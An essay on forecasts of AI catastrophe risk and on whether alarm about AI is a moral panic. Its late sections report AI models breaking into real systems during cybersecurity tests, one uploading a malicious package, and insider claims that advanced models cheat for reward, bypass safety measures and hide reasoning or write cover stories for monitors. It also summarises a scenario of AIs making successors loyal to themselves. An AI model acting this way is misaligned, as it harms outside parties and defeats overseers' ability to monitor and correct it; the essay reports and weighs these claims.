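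Superforecasters estimated a 4 percent chance that nuclear weapons would cause a catastrophe by 2100, higher than their estimate for AI. But they thought nuclear weapons were about one-fifth as likely as AI to cause extinction.

Teams with low and high forecasts of AI risk both argued from history. Those with low forecasts said that an event killing nearly everyone was very unlikely on any reading of the base rate, and that AI enthusiasts had often overpromised. They added that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places such as the Sahara, where some two million live. Teams with high forecasts replied that AI had recently exceeded predictions. Some noted that 78 years remained until 2100 and argued that computers would become far more powerful in that time even if they improved only a fraction as much as they had in the previous 78 years.

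Four months of discussion changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because forecasts about 2100 would not be checked soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. However, people without this bias would make the same forecasts if they thought the danger begins only with much more capable systems.

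Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088 percent. Superforecasters did well on this measure mainly by predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with each other, so the pattern doesn't necessarily mean that better forecasters were less worried.

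The experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42 percent of them and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, whose members have worried about AI for years. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* also noted that about half of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters.

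The commenters also found that, in a survey of the public, people gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when asked for a percentage. An institute employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that people used to thinking about probabilities were probably less susceptible. Even so, it would be unwise to rely on the difference between 0.0001 percent and 0.001 percent.

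### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

In April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned experts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the typical concerned participant.

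Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Arguments may not fully explain even these small changes, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4.

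Misunderstanding was not the main problem, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The participants therefore looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have answers by 2030 and would change people's minds about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute gives an example of a fairly informative crux. A sceptic who puts the risk at 1 percent thinks some event has a 20 percent chance of happening. If it happens, the sceptic will raise the estimate to 3.37 percent, and if it doesn't, lower it to 0.41 percent. The two possible estimates have to average out to the present one:

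0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%.

One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether testers would show before 2030 that an AI system could act autonomously in the outside world, including resisting attempts to shut it down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Another strong crux was whether people they respected would change their minds.

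The groups also drew on different historical evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so they considered sudden human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started with what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents.

The two histories can be reconciled. In most places the large mammals took many human generations to disappear, so their extinction is better evidence about which species eventually prevails than about how quickly it does so. The groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes less severe than extinction. The sceptics then gave a median probability of 30 percent, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very unhappy.

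The sceptics were more concerned than the 0.12 percent figure suggests. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1 percent chance of mass death than to a 25 percent chance.

### Checking the forecasts in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. Four were about progress in AI: scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), academic knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

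| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more severely. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

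Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did worse than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the existing trend. The choice of questions favored these rules, since many asked about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than an individual's forecast. It may have slightly beaten the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

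The institute had hoped to use participants' short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term fears to trust, but it found almost no correlation between that accuracy and concern about existential risk. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.

### The expert panel in 2026

The institute now surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel every month. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Asking the same people repeatedly shows who changes their mind and when.

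Superforecasters have changed their forecasts more than experts have. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. By spring 2026, superforecasters expected some milestones sooner than experts did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Their median date for AI to complete most software tasks that take a person eight hours was 2028, while the experts' was 2030.

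In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. It made estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates for each scenario, and a later post gives their overall estimates.

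| Experts' assumption about progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| None | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If AI progress is rapid, the estimated risk is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. Both optimists and pessimists said rapid progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some of the optimists thought the danger was real but would be averted, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

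The overall figure of 5 percent by 2100 is lower than the 12 percent that AI experts gave in 2022, even though AI advanced faster than most of them expected. The institute asked different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The panel represents more professions than the 30 or so AI experts in the tournament did.

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. Experts gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Superforecasters are apparently willing to predict harm from AI when it resembles accidents and cyberattacks that have happened before.

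A survey's estimate of the risk of "catastrophe" depends on how it defines the word. *Prioritizing Risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, reports a more than 10 percent chance of "catastrophic" outcomes within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. The study counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, so its estimates are less alarming than they look beside the panel's 0.3 percent by 2030.

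The panel also expects rapid AI progress to bring large benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert predicts that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria will kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow.

### AI models as forecasters

In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting. On 11 September the institute launched a dashboard that collects four leading models' estimates of catastrophic risk. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the models' median estimate for an AI catastrophe was 0.47 percent by 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. It reports that the 2050 and 2100 figures were two to three times those of human experts. The models'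 estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

It is unclear how much weight these numbers deserve. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and says researchers now need to learn how far that success extends to other kinds of questions. The models have the same problem as superforecasters, since their skill was shown on questions that could soon be checked. They were also trained on what people write about AI risk, so their agreement with human forecasters is not independent confirmation.

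### Base rates when a technology moves fast

The two rules that beat individual forecasters in 2025 both rely on history. The "no change" rule predicts that a quantity will stay where it is, while the trend rule predicts that it will keep changing at the same rate. Their predictions are nearly the same for a slow-moving quantity but soon diverge for AI.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the software tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours. Under the "no change" rule, the forecast for the end of the year would have been 1.5 hours, while the panel's experts predicted 3.4. On 8 May METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours, so most of the increase the experts had predicted by the end of the year came within three weeks.

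Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds the same error in many forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own. He expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20. A forecaster who sees the first rise and keeps adding two points will underestimate the score by more each time.

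In a late 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In 2025, the panel gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the result.

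These failures also undermine the sceptics' argument in the tournament that people who forecast AI have a history of promising too much. That was a fair summary in 2022. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasters have tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. But since 2022 they have mostly underestimated progress, so a base rate drawn from their earlier errors may be outdated.

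History has been a poor guide to what AI models could do, but the assumption that the world changes slowly has held up fairly well for the economy. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now. However, a catastrophe might happen faster than economic change, since some of the dangers don't depend on wide adoption.

Neither extending a trend nor assuming "no change" helps forecasters estimate the risk of human extinction. There is no trend to extend, and a forecast of "no change" would be correct every year until extinction happened.

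### Why errors about progress don't settle the risk

The simplest way to separate the two questions is to split the risk into two factors. Leaving aside disasters caused by weaker systems,

chance of catastrophe = chance that very advanced AI arrives × chance that it then causes a catastrophe.

Fast progress on tests raises the first factor but gives much less information about the second, which depends on what the systems try to do, whether people can control them and how governments react.

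After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225 percent for extinction from AI by 2100. Under this assumption, their median for human extinction rose to 1 percent. The AI experts, only about 20 people, went from 2 percent to 6 percent. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen once advanced AI existed.

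In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about AI and biological weapons. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a major human-caused epidemic was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI reached certain capabilities. An expert who expected those capabilities to arrive later than they do should raise their estimate of the risk when they arrive. But the fivefold increase was the experts' own judgement, and the arrival of the capabilities would not show whether it was correct.

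The 2025 results count somewhat against the superforecasters. Multiplying the probabilities in the table makes the four AI outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters', but the true advantage is far smaller because the outcomes were not independent. Rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four. People who misjudged AI progress that badly might also have misjudged how AI will behave, so they could reasonably hold their low estimates of risk less firmly. But experts were surprised too, and someone can predict progress perfectly while being wrong about danger. For example, an engineer who expected every advance since 2022 might also have expected developers to keep each new system under control.

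How people will respond to AI is harder to forecast than test scores. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. The technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, largely came true, but most of those about politics and culture did not. Nardo thinks politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI turns out, which would make a good record of predicting capabilities less useful over time.

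The next large group of tournament questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts gave it 9 percent. Most of the cruxes from 2023 will also be settled in 2030, but the people who chose them expected even one of the best to close only about a twentieth of the gap between the two sides.

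## Whether the alarm over AI is a moral panic

People who think the alarm over AI is excessive often call it a moral panic. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI, says that every important new technology, from electric lighting to the internet, has set off such a panic. According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, acknowledged to Canadian members of parliament that many people who warned about earlier technologies were wrong, but said that some were right, as with nuclear weapons.

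The term "moral panic" may fit some fears about AI better than others. People worry about harms that AI already causes or soon could, such as cheating, fraud and hacking, and about a catastrophe that may never come. Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic (concern, hostility, consensus, disproportion and volatility) lead to different conclusions about these two kinds of fear.

### Concern and hostility

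Polls clearly show public concern about AI. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Early in 2026 the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman summarised Western polls in the Otago Daily Times' *Tempering the power of the machine*. He wrote that people expected AI to worsen almost everything they cared about, and wanted more regulation by three to one.

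Much of this concern is about ordinary life and doesn't depend on believing that AI will kill anyone. In Pew's survey, 53 percent expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, and 50 percent expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships.

Hostility is harder to judge. Cohen's folk devils were teenagers with little power, and students who use chatbots fit that description fairly well. The decision by New York City's schools to block ChatGPT in January 2023, partly for fear of cheating, was a small technopanic of the kind Marwick described. Four months later the schools chancellor lifted the ban and blamed it on "knee-jerk fear".

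People who fear an AI catastrophe mostly blame a few companies and their executives, who are rich, have access to governments and can defend themselves publicly. Unlike the mods and rockers, some of these executives also warn of the danger themselves.

Garland adds the condition that alarmed people see the conduct as a symptom of moral decline, which separates the fears about AI in a similar way. Worries that AI makes people lazy or lonely have that moral tone, but the fear of losing control of a machine doesn't depend on anyone's character.

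### How far people agree

A moral panic also requires a broad and unified negative reaction, and the American government has not joined one. Michael Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, quotes President Trump's promise on 19 September to "cherish" the AI industry and to deal with anything bad through the existing courts. Lind agrees that existing laws, with some changes, can handle any threat from AI. He says Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, came to a similar conclusion, but in the post he quotes, she also says that "we can and must pursue any new efforts" while enforcing the old laws. Existing law also works largely by punishing companies after they do harm, which is reasonable for fraud but would not help with an irreversible catastrophe.

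Experts agree that the danger deserves attention but disagree about how large it is. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement gave no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 percent and someone who put it at 50 percent could both sign it.

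Later that year, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. Yet 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Only about 15 percent of those invited took part, and they may not be typical. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only outsiders and journalists are worried.

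In the most recent survey of experts, the 2026 forecasting panel, the median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 5 percent. The members of the public on the panel were less pessimistic than the experts about smaller AI disasters. If newspapers had frightened the public out of proportion to what experts believe, the public should have been more pessimistic than the experts.

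### Whether the fear comes and goes

In Pew's yearly surveys, the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It was still 51 percent in 2024 and 50 percent in 2025. The alarm rose suddenly, as moral panics do, but did not fade over the next two years. Alarm among specialists is much older, as Turing's and Wiener's warnings show.

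Tyler Austin Harper, who teaches environmental studies at Bates College, argues in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024) that fear of extinction rises sharply when science, technology and politics change quickly, then subsides as people get used to the changes. His main parallel is the 1920s, when people had just lived through a world war and a pandemic.

*The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Carmona, 2024), a Spanish summary of Harper's essay, lists several of his examples of extinction panic. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots wipe out humanity. The Japanese biologist Makoto Nishimura took the play so seriously that he tried to build benevolent robots. In 1924 Winston Churchill published an essay called "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" Harper thinks elites spread such fears partly because they are anxious about losing their privileges.

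The parallel is less reassuring than it seems. Churchill's 1924 essay asked whether a bomb the size of an orange might be made that could destroy a town. He had the size wrong, but 21 years later a single bomb destroyed Hiroshima. Troubled times may explain why people were ready to believe in such a weapon, but they did not make it any less possible.

Harper's pattern is also hard to test, because most decades contain enough trouble to explain a scare afterwards. Carmona's summary mentions further waves of fear in the early nineteenth century, the Cold War, and the 1960s and 1970s, so the panics don't come at hundred-year intervals.

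Harper still wants citizens to press governments to treat the threats as urgent and pay for solutions. He objects to fatalism because people who believe that doom is certain can excuse themselves from acting. One of his examples of successful action is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Fear of those weapons was part of the panic of the 1920s, and it helped produce the treaty, which most armies in the next war largely observed.

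### Press incentives

The best evidence for a panic is the press coverage of AI. *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) traces how that coverage escalated. In 2022 reporters wrote mostly about copyright and cheating. In February 2023 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a conversation in which Microsoft's chatbot had tried to break up his marriage. By June the cover of *Time* read "The End of Humanity". The paper quotes two analysts who describe a tech panic as "a game of one-upmanship", in which the more outlandish claims do better.

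Something similar happened within a few hours on 24 November 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees doubted their companies could safely release their strongest models. The headline on the page called the models "too powerful to ever release", although some insiders thought the problem was fixable. Raw Story published *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026) about five hours later.

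The danger from AI could be large even if headlines exaggerate it, and Weiss-Blatt and colleagues accept that AI can pose real threats. But they define a technopanic as an intense public, political and academic response to a technology, without mentioning whether the response is proportionate to the danger, so a strong reaction to a real danger would also count.

Their signs of a technopanic have the same weakness. The signs include religious language, references to films such as *The Terminator*, demands for sweeping controls, and a failure to consider what those controls would cost. The last is a serious fault, because a ban on useful AI could do harm. The others mostly concern style. One of their examples of extreme rhetoric is Max Tegmark's claim that a superintelligence would probably destroy humanity because it was competent and had the wrong goals. Tegmark was rejecting the idea, familiar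 from *The Terminator*, that AI would do so because it had turned evil or conscious.

Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors also complain that talk of extinction gets most of the attention while other risks are played down. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested a version of this claim in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. People who read headlines about an AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which still worried them more. The experiments tested what readers think, so they can't show whether politicians or funders neglect one danger for another.

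### What AI systems have done so far

Disproportion is the hardest criterion to apply, because people dispute the size of a harm even after it happens. One 2019 prediction was that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. In a CSIS essay, James Lewis treats it as a false alarm because COVID killed 7 million. That is roughly the number of confirmed deaths, but the World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in its first two years alone.

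The events of 2026 make the debate over AI more concrete. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three.

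Human error played a large part in Anthropic's incidents, and a reckless model is different from one that is trying to escape. The harm the incidents caused belongs with that of other computer intrusions, but they are more troubling as evidence about a future loss of control, because the models had reasons to stop and carried on. They don't show that a model would resist being shut down, which most catastrophe scenarios require.

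The tests also complicate an argument in *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026). Duncan, a software engineer, thinks people should worry about cheap hacking with AI and not about a rogue superintelligence. But nobody had asked the models in these tests to attack real companies. The two dangers overlap if a system built for hacking can choose the wrong target by itself.

The staff fears that Mills reported are about stronger, unreleased models. More than two dozen sources told her that such models at Anthropic and OpenAI had become difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Developers train these models by rewarding them for passing tests, and the models get better at cheating for the reward, sometimes by bypassing safety measures. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but according to the sources, the most advanced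 models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

Anonymous testimony has limits. "Many employees" could be a small share of the thousands who work at the two companies, and those who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. But these employees have seen models that outsiders can't test, and they say hidden reasoning has already happened. Neither company dismissed the concern in its reply to Axios. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security.

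None of this measures the catastrophe itself. Even the superforecasters' 2022 estimate of a roughly 2 percent chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 implies about 16 million expected deaths. If that estimate is anywhere near right, a great deal of alarm would be proportionate. But the estimate is a judgement, whereas Goode relied on a count of past harms. Critics can prove that particular headlines and the ban in New York's schools were disproportionate, but calling the fear of catastrophe disproportionate remains an opinion about how likely the catastrophe is.

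### Warnings from the people who build it

Critics have two explanations for why AI companies warn about their own products. One is advertising, since warning that a machine might end the world implies that it is powerful. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, someone from the industry announces that it will kill everyone, because attention brings investment. Lewis makes much the same charge in a piece published by CSIS. The other is regulation. Duncan accuses a handful of companies of using fear to keep everyone else out of the technology.

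Both motives are plausible, but they don't show that the warnings are false. The journalist Hamilton Nolan says Anthropic stole his book to train its models, yet his *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously* treats the company's motives as a separate question from what people should reasonably fear. Companies and investors can also profit from dismissing the danger. A firm like a16z stands to lose money if strict rules hold back the companies it owns.

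A company's self-interested warning is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because the company might have given it even if AI were safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that companies would warn about it 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent if it were not. A warning should then raise their estimate only to about 13 percent. If a company instead admitted something that hurt its business, which it would do 30 percent of the time if the danger were real and 5 percent if it were not, the estimate should rise from 10 percent to 40 percent.

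The most informative statements are therefore those that could hurt the company making them. When executives say that AI will be enormously powerful, they are also making a sales pitch. Admitting that a model broke into someone else's computers is worse for business, though a company may disclose an incident because it expects the news to come out anyway. Proposals for new laws fall in between. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei's latest essay on slowing AI sets out what legislation should contain and describes steps Anthropic has taken on its own. Rules that bind Anthropic would burden it, but might burden a smaller rival more.

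Marketing also can't explain all the warnings. Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival in February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely. The Axios sources were anonymous, and their claims could delay products that their employers want to sell. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* before he worked at OpenAI, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company when he left in 2024, although he expected to lose his shares.

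Sincere insiders can still be wrong. People who already feared AI were more likely to take jobs in AI safety, and they work with others who share the fear. Their testimony is most useful when they describe what a model did, which an outsider with access could check. They have less of an advantage over outsiders when they predict how a much stronger model will affect the world.

### Bregman's two groups of experts

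In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) uses experts' forecasting records to decide whom to believe. He describes one group of experts who make reasonable statements about AI and have been wrong for a decade, and another whose statements seem insane but have been right. He listened to the first group for years, but changed his mind as AI kept learning to do things they had said it couldn't.

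Bregman's example of the first group is Ed Zitron, a writer who has repeatedly announced that AI has peaked. Luu graded Zitron's predictions in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, and by Bregman's count 25 of the 26 were wrong. Bregman's example of the second group is Kokotajlo, who predicted in 2021 that AI agents would be browsing the web by 2026. Kokotajlo is also the lead author of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. Researchers catch these systems making their successor loyal to the systems themselves, and in 2030 an AI kills most of humanity with biological weapons. Bregman says the world is running five months ahead of this schedule.

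The comparison is lopsided, because it sets one of the worst sceptical forecasters against one of the best alarmed ones. Luu chose Zitron as the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had seen, but Zitron may not be typical. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a more careful kind of sceptic, including Arvind Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Zitron's mistakes do not count against these sceptics, who accept that AI is improving rapidly but doubt that it will transform the world within a few years.

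Bregman also says that the successful forecasters simply looked at a graph of progress and assumed that the line would keep rising exponentially. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for his predictions about technology, used much the same method, but Luu's *futurist predictions* puts his accuracy at 7 percent. In 2001, for example, he expected people to have unlimited lifespans by 2011. His best-known forecast, human-level AI by 2029, is still open and looks much less foolish than it did. The method has worked well for AI recently, but not for everything its users applied it to.

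More seriously, Bregman's evidence is mostly about what AI can do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament gave little reason to trust accurate short-term forecasters more about catastrophe. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, a detailed scoring of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, calls his predictions very impressive but notes that even their accuracy fell from year to year.

Progress ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027* has the same limitation, since the parts that have come true are about capability and the frightening parts come later. Each added step also makes a scenario less likely. If four more things had to happen, each with a 70 percent chance once the previous one had, the chance of all four would be 24 percent, which is still an appalling risk but far from a certainty.

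Bregman's argument works better against people who dismiss the danger because they think AI is a hoax, since they based their sense of safety on forecasts that failed. Williams thinks the alarmed forecasters have been right about the direction of AI but may be wrong about the speed and scale of what follows, which is about as far as the evidence allows him to go. He admits that none of the sceptics' arguments is decisive, so sceptics have to accept that the catastrophe might happen.

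Bregman ends a video version of his argument by asking viewers to call their representatives, protest, donate to AI safety groups and talk to other people. In *Do we really need to panic about AI?* (2026), Kevin Foster finds this ludicrous because he thinks someone who expects armageddon should do more than call a senator. But a large danger doesn't make drastic action more effective. Ordinary political pressure helped bring about the test ban of 1963, and anyone who hopes to slow AI needs governments to cooperate.

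A successful campaign against a real harm can also go too far. In the *Otago Daily Times*, Bregman compared a future movement against AI with the temperance activists who won a constitutional ban on alcohol in the United States. Alcohol was doing serious damage, but Americans repealed the ban within fifteen years.
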